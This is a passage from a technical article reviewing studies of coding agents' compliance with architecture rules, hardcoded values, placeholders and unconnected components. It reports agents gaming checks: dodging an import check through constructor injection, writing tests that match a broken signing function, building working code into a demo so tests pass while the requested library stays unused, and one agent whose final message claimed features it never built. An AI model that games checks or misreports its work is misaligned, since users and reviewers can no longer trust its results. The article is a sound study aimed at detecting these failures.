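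Many architecture rules can't be checked reliably by a program. Of the 251 architectural checks that ContextCov generated for twelve Python repositories, 93 needed a model's judgement. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated dependency rules and could turn only 176 of them into import checks.

Even when a program can decide whether code follows a rule, the rule can be mistranslated into a check. VS Code's instruction file lists four subdirectories of `workbench` and says what each one contains. ContextCov's check prohibits files anywhere else in `workbench`. But in Sharma's example, the code that calls the path function is in `workbench/common`, which is not one of the four, so the check would reject a folder that the project already uses.

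Such errors are fairly common. Human annotators confirmed about 83% of a sample of 384 violations reported by ContextCov's checks. Ghimire and Damian's checker flagged 51 rules as already broken when the developers wrote them, but human review confirmed only 33. In 15 cases, the formal version of the rule did not match the original sentence. Teams therefore have to review model-generated checks before letting them block an agent's work.

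### A violation that passes the tests

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a task-management program with an architecture much like the shop's. It has seven components: a router that receives web requests, an event bus, and five services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. There are six rules:

- Services never call each other directly.
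- Each service has sole access to its own data.
- Only the router handles web requests.
- A task's status can only move forward.
- The program uses no external packages.
- Each service has its own file.

One feature was hard to build within these rules. When someone comments on a task, the person assigned to it should get a notification. The comment service records which task the comment belongs to, but only the task service records the assignee, and the comment service may not call the task service. The shop's refund feature has the same problem with the order total.

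The shortest solution breaks the first rule:

```
// comment-service.ts
import { tasks } from "./task-service";

add(taskId, text) {
  this.comments.push({ taskId, text });
  const assigneeId = tasks.get(taskId).assigneeId;
  bus.publish("comment.added", { taskId, assigneeId });
}
```

A functional test might assign a task to Ana, post a comment and check that Ana receives a notification. This code passes. An import check would report the import, but the agent could then remove it and have the program's startup code hand the task service to the comment service:

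```
// comment-service.ts
constructor(tasks) { this.tasks = tasks; }
```

The comment service now calls `this.tasks.get(taskId)`. The functional test still passes, and so does the import check, even though one service still calls the other. Some agents in Canedo's trials passed one service to another in this way.

A conforming solution leaves the lookup to the notification service, which keeps its own record of assignees and learns about them from events:

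```
// notification-service.ts
bus.subscribe("task.assigned",
  e => this.assignees.set(e.taskId, e.assigneeId));
bus.subscribe("comment.added",
  e => this.notify(this.assignees.get(e.taskId)));
```

This version passes the test and follows the rules, but it can miss an assignee, whereas the direct call always reads the current one. If a task can be created with an assignee and the task service publishes `task.assigned` only for later changes, the notification service has no record of that person and Ana gets no notification.

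Some of Canedo's agents instead had the router supply the missing data when it created the comment. Canedo describes this solution as clean, but also counts coordination between services through the router among the violations that imports don't reveal. The six rules don't say whether the router may combine data from two services, so even a careful reviewer could either accept this solution or count it as a violation.

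### Five ways to write the same architecture

Canedo's main question was whether the format of the specification affects the result. The five versions were:

- ordinary prose
- Mermaid diagrams, which are diagrams written as text, with a numbered list of rules and the reasons for the main decisions
- the Mermaid version plus an OpenAPI description, a formal list of the program's web routes and their data
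- a C4 model, which describes a system as nested containers and components
- TypeScript interfaces, which declare each service's functions and data types in code, with rules about imports

Six models each built the program three times from each version, for a total of 90 trials. Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 10 without being told which version the agent had received. The overall score is the average of its grades for architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules.

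| Model | Best format | Worst format | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mermaid, 8.50 | C4, 8.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | TypeScript, 7.50 | OpenAPI, 6.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | Mermaid, 6.92 | Prose, 6.08 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | C4, 6.83 | Prose, 5.75 | 1.08 |
| Haiku 4.5 | OpenAPI, 7.25 | Prose, 5.58 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAPI, 6.92 | TypeScript, 4.50 | 2.42 |

Canedo counts Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 as the strong models and concludes that format matters little for them and more for the four weaker models. The scores only partly support this, because the spread for GPT-5 is slightly larger than for GPT-5-mini. Results also varied widely within a single format. Haiku's three attempts from the Mermaid version, for example, scored 5.50, 5.75 and 8.00. With so few attempts, a difference of one or two points between formats could be chance. Canedo calls the finding exploratory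 and reports no significance tests.

For Haiku, automatic checks for rule violations showed the same pattern as the judge's assessments. They found ten violations in the three programs built from prose, though seven of these were in one program. They found four with Mermaid, two each with OpenAPI and C4, and none with TypeScript interfaces.

Canedo relies most on *route coverage*, the share of the 25 specified web routes that the program handles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, covered 33% of the routes with prose, Mermaid or OpenAPI, 67% with C4 and 100% with TypeScript interfaces. Canedo says a threefold improvement like this needs no statistical test.

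But 33%, 67% and 100% are the averages that three trials produce if each scores either 0% or 100%, so the improvement may only be the difference between one successful trial and three. The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the judge's scores of about 7 out of 10 for the completeness of Flash's programs, possibly because the automatic check failed to recognise the routes in some of them.

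### When the judge and the checks disagree

Canedo also combined several automatic checks into a compliance percentage for each program. This percentage correlated only weakly (0.21) with the judge's scores for rule compliance. In 11 of the 90 trials, the checks found no violation but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10, for reasons such as services being passed in through a constructor. In another trial, the judge gave a 10 to a program in which one service imported another. The programs Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from TypeScript interfaces scored 100% on the automatic checks but received the judge's lowest average score in the experiment.

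The correlation is weak partly because the automatic percentage mixes communication between services with matters such as route coverage and file layout. It also leaves little variation to compare, because 24 of the 30 combinations of model and format averaged above 90%.

The judge isn't a reliable standard either. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of the programs, its scores for rule compliance averaged 1.27 points higher than Sonnet's, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.37. Canedo did not compare either model's grades with those of human reviewers. A high score from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that code follows the rules. Passing an import check is also weak evidence when the rule covers more than imports.

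### When nobody specifies a structure

Canedo ran three more trials in which Sonnet 4.6 received the features, routes and data fields but no architecture. All three programs covered every route and had a working demonstration, but none had an event bus. The agent wrote request handlers around one shared data store, and the judge gave these programs an average of 3 out of 10 for architecture, compared with 7.67 for those built from prose.

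Canedo takes this gap as evidence that guidance on architecture improves quality. But the judge graded the programs against an architecture that the agent had never seen, so the low score shows only that Sonnet doesn't arrive at this design by itself. A shared store may be a sensible choice for a small program that keeps its data in memory.

The automatic checks found no violations in these programs and scored them 96.8% for compliance. Components that exchange data through a shared store rarely need to import each other, so a program can pass a check that looks only for forbidden imports between services even when it lacks the intended architecture. The shop's checker would report every service that imports the shared store, because the store isn't on its list of what the architecture allows.

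*Architecture without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews, as Ghimire and Damian report. Canedo's three trials show how this can happen. The prompt specified only features, and the agent's decision to use a shared store changed nothing that a user would notice or a functional test would detect.

Canedo reports that Konrad and colleagues propose three layers of governance, including checks that compare the generated code's dependency graph with declared constraints. Someone has to declare those constraints before the checks can work.

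### What additional constraints cost

Specifying a structure may make the program less likely to work. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, had agents build the server for a blogging platform from a fixed description of its 19 endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. The prompt also named one of eight web frameworks and imposed zero to three structural requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database, and an *object-relational mapper* (ORM), a library that translates between database rows and program objects. This gave 80 tasks. The researchers tested seven models, most of them in two harnesses, although three models attempted only 16 of the tasks.

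A suite of 291 assertions checked each server's behavior. For the combinations of model and harness that did well without structural requirements, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all three requirements applied.

Canedo describes this as the effect of adding architectural constraints, but most of the loss came from the database. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement:

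| Added requirement | Change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| Layered architecture | −9.1 points |
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| SQLAlchemy (ORM) | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize (ORM) | −0.6 points |

An agent that has to use a database must write a schema and queries, and it can make mistakes in either. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, one of the weaker models, faulty queries and database runtime errors accounted for almost half of the logic errors.

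The effect of requiring a layered architecture also varied by model, so the average loss of nine points doesn't predict how much a particular model will lose. In the 16-task set, GPT-5.2 passed 78.2% of the assertions without structural requirements and 49.3% when it had to use layers. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with layers in both harnesses, rising from 95.6% to 97.0% in one of them.

The loss was almost entirely in how the servers behaved. When the researchers also set a program's score to zero for breaking a structural requirement, the average score fell by at most 2.7 points for any combination of model, harness and number of requirements. So the agent usually produced the requested structure when the prompt stated it and the agent built everything in one session.

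The architecture check, however, was more lenient than the prompt, which allowed each layer to depend only on the layer directly below. A program passed the check if it had at least three of the four layers as separate directories and no layer imported from one above it. A request handler that skipped the service layer and imported the data-access code would have passed, even though it broke the prompt's rule.

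In 20 further tasks, agents had to restore features that the researchers had removed from existing layered programs. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.2 in OpenHands, solved 55% of the tasks. The study had no version of these programs without layers for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the architecture contributed to the failures.

The results of Canedo and of Dente and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, although the first seem to show that specifying an architecture helps and the second that it hurts. Canedo varied the format of a fixed set of rules, while Dente and colleagues varied the number of requirements in a fixed format. The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Canedo mostly measured whether programs followed the architecture and never tested their behaviour in detail, so the experiment could have missed a loss of function. Canedo's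 program also kept its data in memory, which avoided the most damaging requirement in the other study.

Both results can therefore be true. Agents are more likely to build a structure if the prompt specifies it, and they may make more functional mistakes while doing so. The comment notification shows one way this can happen, since the conforming solution depends on an extra event that the direct call doesn't need. The shop's team may accept a lower chance that refunds work on the first attempt in exchange for separate services, provided its tests catch the mistakes.

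In the main trials of both experiments, agents built one small program from an empty folder, using models that newer ones have since replaced. The results don't show how well current models would do, or whether agents would preserve the structure during weeks of later changes.

### Giving the agent the results of checks

An agent can also receive an architecture rule as an error message. Sharma tested this with ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. A model first wrote an `AGENTS.md` for each of the 12 repositories from its documentation and configuration. GPT-5.2 then attempted every task in the OpenCode harness under three conditions: with the instruction file alone, with up to five rounds of comments from a second model, and with up to five rounds of results from ContextCov's checks.

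| Feedback | Changes without a violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% shows that agents correct their work when a check reports a violation. Compliance with the rules themselves may not have improved as much, because the same checks supplied the feedback and graded the changes. Where a check was based on a misreading of the instruction file, the agent raised its score by following that misreading.

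The 50.3% is doubtful for another reason. Sharma also had the second model grade the final changes. For the agents that had received its comments, both its grades and ContextCov's checks gave 151 changes without a violation and an average of 1.01 violations. Two such different measures are unlikely to agree exactly, so the 50.3% may be the second model's own grade, reported in the wrong place.

The improvement in solved tasks is uncertain too. The p-values were 0.031 against no feedback and 0.046 against the second model's comments. Sharma did not correct them for the three comparisons, and neither would be significant at the usual 5% level after a standard correction.

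Sharma reports that no architectural violations remained with ContextCov's feedback, but does not say how many there were without it. SWE-bench Lite consists mostly of small bug fixes, which give an agent few chances to break an architecture rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, applied executable checks to larger features. Their method has four steps:

1. The model divides the requested feature into smaller requirements.
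2. For each requirement, it plans a chain of functions and cites code in the repository that supports each connection.
3. It turns the plan into two sets of checks. Architecture checks test whether the planned functions exist, connect as intended and pass on the right data. Behaviour checks test outputs, edge cases and changes of state.
4. It writes the code and runs the checks until they all pass or it reaches the limit on interactions.

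Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that kept the same plan as text. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the executable version passed 71.8% of the functional tests and the textual version 43.8%. Canedo cites this 28-point gap in support of executable specifications, but it comes only from the 30 tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words. On tasks with shorter instructions, the two versions performed similarly.

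The researchers also removed parts of the method and measured the results on all 30 tasks:

| Version | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|
| Both sets of checks | 70.7% |
| Behaviour checks only | 66.6% |
| Architecture checks only | 64.0% |
| No checks | 62.6% |

Adding the architecture checks to the behaviour checks improved the result by 4.1 points, but each figure has a standard deviation of between 5 and 6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report that, on a larger set of 100 tasks, CodeSpec passed more tests than the plain Mini-SWE-Agent harness (55.0% against 49.6%) but completed fewer whole tasks (17 against 24).

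CodeSpec's architecture checks also wouldn't enforce the event-bus rule, because they require connections to exist and the rule forbids one. The model derives the checks from its own plan, so if the plan has billing call the order service, the checks will require that call. They are better suited to finding components that the agent left unconnected. To enforce a prohibition, a team needs a check based on its own rule, such as the list of allowed pairs for the shop.

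Adding such a check to an existing project can be awkward. Ghimire and Damian found 33 confirmed violations, so 18% of the 184 rules were already broken on the day the developers wrote them, usually by older code, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. A check that blocks every violation would then fail on its first run, and an agent that only had to add refunds might start rewriting unrelated services. ContextCov can limit its checks to changed lines, so that older violations don't block new work.

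Ghimire and Damian also looked for new violations in 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) to code that the rules covered. They found them in about five of the 1,728 commits that showed traces of a coding agent (0.29%) and about nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%), too few to show a real difference. The counts also leave out any violation that a developer or an automatic check caught before the commit. If the rate for agents held, 1,000 agent commits to such code would still add about three violations.

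## Hardcoded values, placeholders and components that are never connected

An import check reports forbidden dependencies, but it doesn't show whether the refund code calculates the right amount, whether it contacts the payment provider, or whether the shop ever runs it. An agent can get any of these wrong in code that compiles, respects the architecture and passes its tests.

### Three defects in one feature

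Suppose the shop's agent has followed the event-bus rule. When a customer cancels an order, billing should receive an `order_cancelled` event and send the payment provider a refund request for the order's total, which the shop stores in cents.

A hardcoded refund amount could look like this:

```python
def refund_amount(order):
    return 4999          # should be order.total_cents
```

If the only test uses an order worth 49.99, it passes. Every customer with a different total gets the wrong refund.

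The function that sends the money could be a placeholder:

```python
def send_refund(payment_id, amount):
    # TODO: call the payment provider
    return "refunded"
```

A test that only looks for the answer "refunded" passes, though no money moves.

Or the wiring could be missing, here the line that subscribes the refund handler to the event:

```python
# services/billing/refunds.py
def on_order_cancelled(event):
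    send_refund(event.payment_id, event.total_cents)

# services/billing/main.py
bus.subscribe("order_placed", create_invoice)
# missing: bus.subscribe("order_cancelled", on_order_cancelled)
```

Suppose a shop's billing module has a handler, `on_order_cancelled`, that refunds customers, but the module never subscribes to the cancellation event. A test that calls the handler directly can pass even though customers who cancel never get their refunds. Checking that billing depends on the event bus wouldn't catch the mistake, because billing already uses the bus for invoices.

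Different tests catch these defects:

| Test | Hardcoded amount | Placeholder | Missing wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the function for one order and check what it returns | Missed if the order costs 49.99 | Missed | Missed |
| Call it for orders with different totals | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Call it and check that the payment provider's interface received a request for the right amount | Missed if the order costs 49.99 | Caught | Missed |
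| End-to-end: cancel an order in the running shop and check the provider's test account | Missed if the order costs 49.99 | Caught | Caught |

Only the end-to-end test can catch all three problems, because it is the only one that starts where the customer does. To catch the hardcoded total, it still needs an order with a different total.

### Values that should not be fixed

An agent that can read a test can also copy the expected answer into the program, which programmers call special-casing the test. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published one developer's observations of the coding agent Cline with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. The developer gives the hypothetical example of a Rubik's cube app for which the agent might store particular cube states instead of writing a solver. The app would pass a test that used those states but fail on a new scramble.

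Research on special-casing is part of a wider literature on models that exploit how their success is measured. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites several studies that observed such exploitation in coding tasks. The usual defences are to hide the tests, so that an agent can't copy answers from them, and to vary the inputs, because a fixed answer rarely fits many different inputs.

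Neither defence helps when the fixed value replaces a setting. DryRun Security, a company that sells automated security reviews of code, tested three agents in a study it released in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked on two applications, a tracker for children's allergies and a browser racing game. In the game, all three handled the secret for login tokens badly, and the account mentions hardcoded fallback secrets. The typical form of this defect is a single line:

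```js
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET || "dev-secret";
```

The server uses `JWT_SECRET` to sign the tokens that prove who is logged in. If nobody sets it on the live server, the program signs tokens with a value hardcoded in the source code, and anyone who knows that value can forge a login. Every login test passes with either secret, no matter how many inputs are tested. To catch the defect, a test has to try starting the server without `JWT_SECRET` and check that it refuses to start.

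A third kind of hardcoding repeats a value that the project already defines in one place. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with Claude. The app's dark mode changes the colour assigned to each role, such as background or text, so it works only if every part of the interface refers to colours by role. The agent kept writing raw colour codes instead, which broke dark mode for whole pages. Meiklejohn doesn't count how often this happened, but it was often enough that he wrote a pre-commit scan to block them.

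The scan works because raw colour codes and many secrets have a recognisable form. The hardcoded 4999 in the refund code looks like any legitimate number in a program, and a scan that reported every number would be useless. Only a test that uses a different order exposes the hardcoded value.

### A project with its core missing

Eric Mann, in *The Agentic Harness Problem*, describes a project that contained placeholders, missing wiring and a signing function that took a shortcut. He gave a team of agents a detailed specification for `tss-ceremony`, a terminal program that animates a *threshold signature*. In this kind of signature, several parties each hold part of a private key and sign a message together, although none of them has the whole key. The agents built it fast, and Mann then found this:

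| Scenes | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Generating the key | Working |
| 5–11 | Signing the message | Placeholders |
| 12–13 | Verification and "impossibility" | Finished, but unreachable |
| 15–19 | Bonus comparison with another protocol, FROST | Working |

`model.go`, the file that chose which scene to display, treated scenes 5 to 14 as one block of placeholders, so a user would never have seen scenes 12 and 13, even though both existed on disk with all their steps and text.

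The signing function, `SignMessage()`, was worse. It produced an ordinary signature with the key of one participant, Party A, instead of a real threshold signature. A code comment called this "simplified signing for demonstration". Mann reports that the agents had correctly written the functions for computing partial signatures and combining them, but `SignMessage()` didn't use them.

The tests passed because the agents had written them to match the broken behaviour. In outline, the difference between such a test and one that follows the specification is one argument:

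```
signature = SignMessage(message)
verify(party_a_public_key, message, signature)    # passes
verify(combined_public_key, message, signature)   # fails
```

Mann calls the test suite comprehensive, and it included round-trip tests and compatibility checks against the cryptography library OpenSSL. But a signature from Party A's key is a valid signature of its type, so it could pass checks of that kind. More tests of the same sort wouldn't have caught the problem. Someone had to take the expected result from the specification, where the combined key is the program's main purpose.

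The code that computed real cryptographic values also wasn't connected to the animated scenes. The scenes received only display settings, so even a finished scene couldn't have displayed the signature. The program ran the actual ceremony after the animation had closed and printed the raw output to the terminal.

Mann traces the gap to how the work was divided. The agents worked on separate milestones, and nobody checked whether any agent had received or completed the one for the signing scenes, so those scenes may never have been assigned. The bonus scenes, which had the lowest priority of the work he mentions, were finished before the core. Mann blames the harness, not the agents. That doesn't explain `SignMessage()`, which an agent did write, but in a way that defeated the function's purpose.

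### Finding placeholders

Mann changed his process afterwards. Every placeholder that an agent introduces now blocks completion until it is gone, and an audit at the end confirms that none remain. The simplest version of such an audit is a text search, which for the shop might be:

```
grep -rniE "TODO|FIXME|NotImplemented|placeholder|simplified" services/
```

This search finds the comment in `send_refund` and would have found the one in `SignMessage()`. It is fast enough to run before every commit. But it detects only the comment, so if the agent deletes that and leaves `return "refunded"`, the search finds nothing even though the work is still missing. An agent told to remove every TODO could do exactly this.

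Mann's other check starts from the specification. Before anyone can mark a milestone complete, a script confirms that every scene number leads to an implementation that isn't a placeholder. If the script can recognise placeholders, it catches the missing scenes 5 to 11 whatever their comments contain. It also catches the unreachable scenes 12 and 13. The program must also build, pass its tests and run once without crashing, but a program full of placeholders can do all of that.

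To address gaps between milestones, Mann now writes the connections into the specification. One milestone produces a `CeremonyResult`, which another must use to display scenes 5 to 11. The specification also includes requirements that agents can turn into tests. For example, scene 12 must display the actual signature values, and the signature must verify against the combined key. An agent that builds a scene must also update `model.go` to use that scene.

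These measures closely match the failures, as expected, since they were designed afterwards. Mann doesn't report a second project that used them, so his account is better evidence of what went wrong than of what would prevent it.

### Components that exist but never run

DryRun's study contains a small, clear case of missing wiring. *Rate limiting* restricts how many requests a client can make in a given time, so that an attacker can't try thousands of passwords. Help Net Security reports that every codebase defined a rate limiter and that no agent connected it to the application. In a typical web server, the missing connection is one line:

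```js
const limiter = rateLimit({ windowMs: 60000, max: 100 });
app.post("/login", login);
// missing, above the route: app.use(limiter);
```

Accounts of the study differ on how much brute-force protection was missing. Grith's *87% of AI-Generated Pull Requests Ship Security Vulnerabilities*, a vendor's blog post, describes login routes with rate limiting and password-reset routes without it. TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), apparently a reprint of the company's press release, lists missing protection against brute-force attacks in every final codebase. In all three accounts, no agent applied the protection everywhere it was needed.

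In the final versions of the game, all three agents had written correct authentication for ordinary web requests but hadn't connected it to the game's WebSocket, a channel that stays open between browser and server. A player without a login could be refused on a web request and still connect through the WebSocket.

DryRun sells the scanner that found these defects and benefits from the conclusion that simpler scanners miss them. Its figures of 143 security issues and at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30 pull requests cover security flaws of every kind, so they don't measure how often agents leave components unconnected. The prompts also contained no security guidance, but an agent that writes a rate limiter has evidently identified the need for one, and a limiter that never runs can make a reviewer think the protection is in place.

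An ordinary login test sends one request, so it passes with or without the rate limiter. A test for the limiter has to send more requests than the limiter allows and check that the server refuses one. The WebSocket needs a separate test that connects without a token and checks that the server closes the connection.

### How mocks hide a missing connection

Many automated tests replace part of the program with a *mock*, a stand-in that the test controls. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and nobody wants a test run to move real money. A test for the refund handler might look like this:

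```python
def test_cancelled_order_is_refunded():
    with patch("billing.refunds.send_refund") as send_refund:
        on_order_cancelled(Event(payment_id="p1", total_cents=4999))
    send_refund.assert_called_once_with("p1", 4999)
```

The test calls the handler directly, so it passes even though billing never subscribes to the event. The test also replaces `send_refund` with a mock, so it passes even if the real function is still a placeholder. A tool that searches for functions without callers may miss the handler too, because the test calls it.

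*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) measured how often agents add mocks. The study examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories that contained files for coding agents. It attributed 48,563 commits to agents because they listed an agent as author or co-author. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits and 26% of the others added mocks. The abstract gives the 36% as a share of all agent commits, but the paper's counts put that share at about 8%.

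Part of the difference comes from which projects use agents. Within the same repositories, the gap was smaller:

| Repositories | Agents' test commits that add mocks (median) | Other test commits that add mocks (median) | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% | Small |
| 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | Negligible |

Hora and Robbes identified mocks by names such as `mock`, `stub` and `fake` in the test code, and a manual check confirmed 94 of 100 cases. Commits made with an agent's help count as human work if they don't credit the agent, which could hide some of the difference between agents and people. On these figures, agents use mocks somewhat more than people do in the projects where agents are most active, and hardly more elsewhere.

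The study counts mocks but not the defects they hide. Whether a mock hides a missing connection depends on what it replaces. If the refund test used the real event bus and mocked only the payment provider, it could publish `order_cancelled` and wait for a refund request. If the subscription were missing, no request would arrive and the test would fail.

A team can put that distinction in its instruction file, but few do. In October 2025, about 102,000 of 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files on GitHub mentioned tests, and about 13,000 mentioned mocks. The Browser Use project's file forbids mocks except for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits with mocks in that project, and two didn't seem to fall under the exception.

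End-to-end tests catch unconnected components only on the paths they follow. Meiklejohn's agent redesigned Zabriskie's festival pages, and the end-to-end suite finished with 543 passes and no failures. On the live site, the cards on the index page did nothing when clicked, because the redesign had reused a component that silently dropped the action it received. Evidently none of the 543 tests clicked a card and checked the result.

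### A complete demo and an unused library

An unconnected component is hardest to notice when a duplicate does its job. An agent may write a duplicate because it hasn't looked for the original. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents successive tasks in real repositories and found that they read 83.6% of the relevant existing code on the first turn and 35.4% on the fifth. But Ma and colleagues found that an agent can also duplicate a component it built itself in the same session.

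The three Microsoft researchers had agents rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the company's library of interface components. The specification was the working original, about 5,800 lines of code built with the web framework React. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular, as a library that other applications could use. In every run, the task file specified standalone, reusable building blocks and ruled out monolithic demos.

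Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to display the library's components. The agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, version 1.0.56, with either Anthropic's Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, 18 runs in all:

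- Without access to the tests, the agent chose its own way to check its work, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- With access and a warning, the agent could run the tests, and its instruction file described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- With access and no warning, the agent could run the tests, and the file told it to verify its work with them.

Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Some names included an expected value, such as a cell height of 34 pixels.

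The researchers also examined four parts of each result: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Each part has to keep track of something, such as the selected rows, and either the library or the demo can do so. The verdicts have technical labels in the study (ND, L2 and L1), but plain names are easier to follow:

| Verdict | In the library | In the demo |
|---|---|---|
| Connected (ND) | Working component | Calls the library |
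| Unused (L2) | Working component | Has its own copy and never calls the library |
| Missing (L1) | Nothing, or only the visual parts | Has the only working version |

The next table gives each run's score out of 222. The number in brackets is how many of the four parts were unused or missing.

| Condition | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
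| Access, warning | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Access, no warning | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

All 11 runs in which the agent used the tests scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. Across the 12 runs with access, 28 of the 48 verdicts were "connected", 12 were "unused" and 8 were "missing". In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced only a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet its closing message listed the library's features as implemented.

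The user asked for a library, but the agents put the working behaviour in the demo, where the tests could reach it, and left the library partly dead code or absent. Ma and colleagues call this *building to the test*. It differs from special-casing because the agents wrote behaviour that worked instead of storing the expected answers. Hiding the tests' code did nothing to prevent it.

Keyboard navigation was the exception, remaining connected in 10 of the 11 runs that produced a demo. The task asked for navigation as a directive, which an Angular page uses by naming it in the template. It asked for sorting and selection as services, which the demo has to call from its own code. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the pattern, but they didn't test it.

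### Ablation

To confirm their reading of the code, the researchers used *no-op ablation*, which replaces a component's body with code that does nothing and checks whether any test notices. For column resizing, they did the following:

1. They found the library method that stored a column's width.
2. They replaced its body and kept its name and parameters, so that the program still compiled.
3. They ran the 29 resizing tests again.

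In simplified form, the change was:

```ts
setColumnWidth(columnId, width) {
  return;        // the original body stored the new width
}
```

The comparison used one run each of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both with access and no warning. Both runs had scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library disabled, the Opus 4.7 version passed 17. The GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 because its demo had its own `resizeColumn` function and never imported the library's.

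Ma and colleagues repeated this for all 12 unused components, and no test result changed. For comparison, they also disabled two connected navigation components. One version fell from 34 passed tests to 19, and the other from 34 to 27. The eight missing components could not be disabled, so the researchers could only judge them by inspecting the code.

An unchanged result may mean that the program doesn't use the component or that the tests don't cover what it does. Comparing the two models rules out the second explanation for resizing, because the results of the same 29 tests changed greatly when the component was connected. An ordinary project has no such comparison, so someone also has to search for the component's callers.

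### What the conditions can and cannot show

The experiment shows that an agent can earn a perfect or near-perfect score on honest, hidden tests while leaving parts of the requested library unused or unwritten. One well-documented case would be enough to show this, and there are seven, four of them with a perfect score. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere, since the study covers only one component library, two models in one harness, and three runs per combination.

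The researchers also conclude that access to the tests brings out the behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than the row of zeros for agents without access suggests. They report that none of these agents delivered a demo, so the researchers wrote one for each run and had it call the library. This meant that no component could be left unused. The row shows only that these agents had put working components into their libraries, and even this has an apparent exception. One Opus 4.7 library had no component for arrow-key navigation, and the researchers' demo supplied what navigation there was. By the study's own definitions, that looks like a missing component, but the table lists it as connected.

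One GPT-5.5 agent with access to the tests requested the test tool's help text but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes, scored 161 and had no bypassed parts. Ma and colleagues infer that using the tests, rather than merely having access to them, triggers the behaviour. But this agent also didn't build a demo, so it had nothing that could bypass the library.

The higher scores cannot be credited to the test results alone, because agents with access also received the demo pages of the React original and worked much longer. The Opus 4.7 runs took 17 to 27 minutes without access and 65 to 221 minutes with it.

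The effect of the warning is unclear too, because the version without it also changed other instructions. It moved the request to verify with the tests into the section headed "Your goal", and it told the agent to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. Opus 4.7 bypassed the library in none of three runs with the warning and two of three without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both of the runs where it saw the warning and used the tests, so the warning was not enough to prevent this.

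Agents without access to the tests wrote their own unit tests, but their libraries still lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. One Opus 4.7 agent considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were sufficient. The best results in the experiment came from four Opus 4.7 runs with access, which passed every test and used the library for all four parts. However, none of these four wrote its own unit tests or included the file needed to publish the library as a package, which the tests didn't measure. All three Opus 4.7 runs without access did both.

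A team that wants the benefit of the tests can write the demo itself, have it import the library, and prevent the agent from changing it. The agent could then pass the tests only by making the library work. This is feasible, since the researchers wrote their own demos for the runs without access to the tests, but they didn't try it with agents that could run the tests. In the shop, the team would run the end-to-end tests on the real `main.py` instead of a test application the agent wrote.

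### Ablation in an ordinary project

The shop's team can also use ablation outside an experiment, by replacing the body of `on_order_cancelled` with `return` and running the end-to-end tests. If they all still pass, the team has something to fix, because either billing never subscribes to the event or no test cancels an order.

Ablation takes one test run per component, so it suits the few components that a new feature depends on better than a whole codebase. The team should count only tests that enter the program the way a user does. The unit test with the mock calls the handler directly, so it would fail if the handler's body were removed, making an unconnected handler look connected.

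Even then, ablation shows only that the program uses a component somewhere, and other places that need the component may not use it. In DryRun's racing game, disabling the authentication code would have broken any test that expected the server to reject a web request without a login. The component would therefore have counted as connected, even though the WebSocket didn't require a login. To find that gap, someone has to list every way into the program and test each one without a login.

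## Benchmarks of one large task: releases, whole repositories and design proposals

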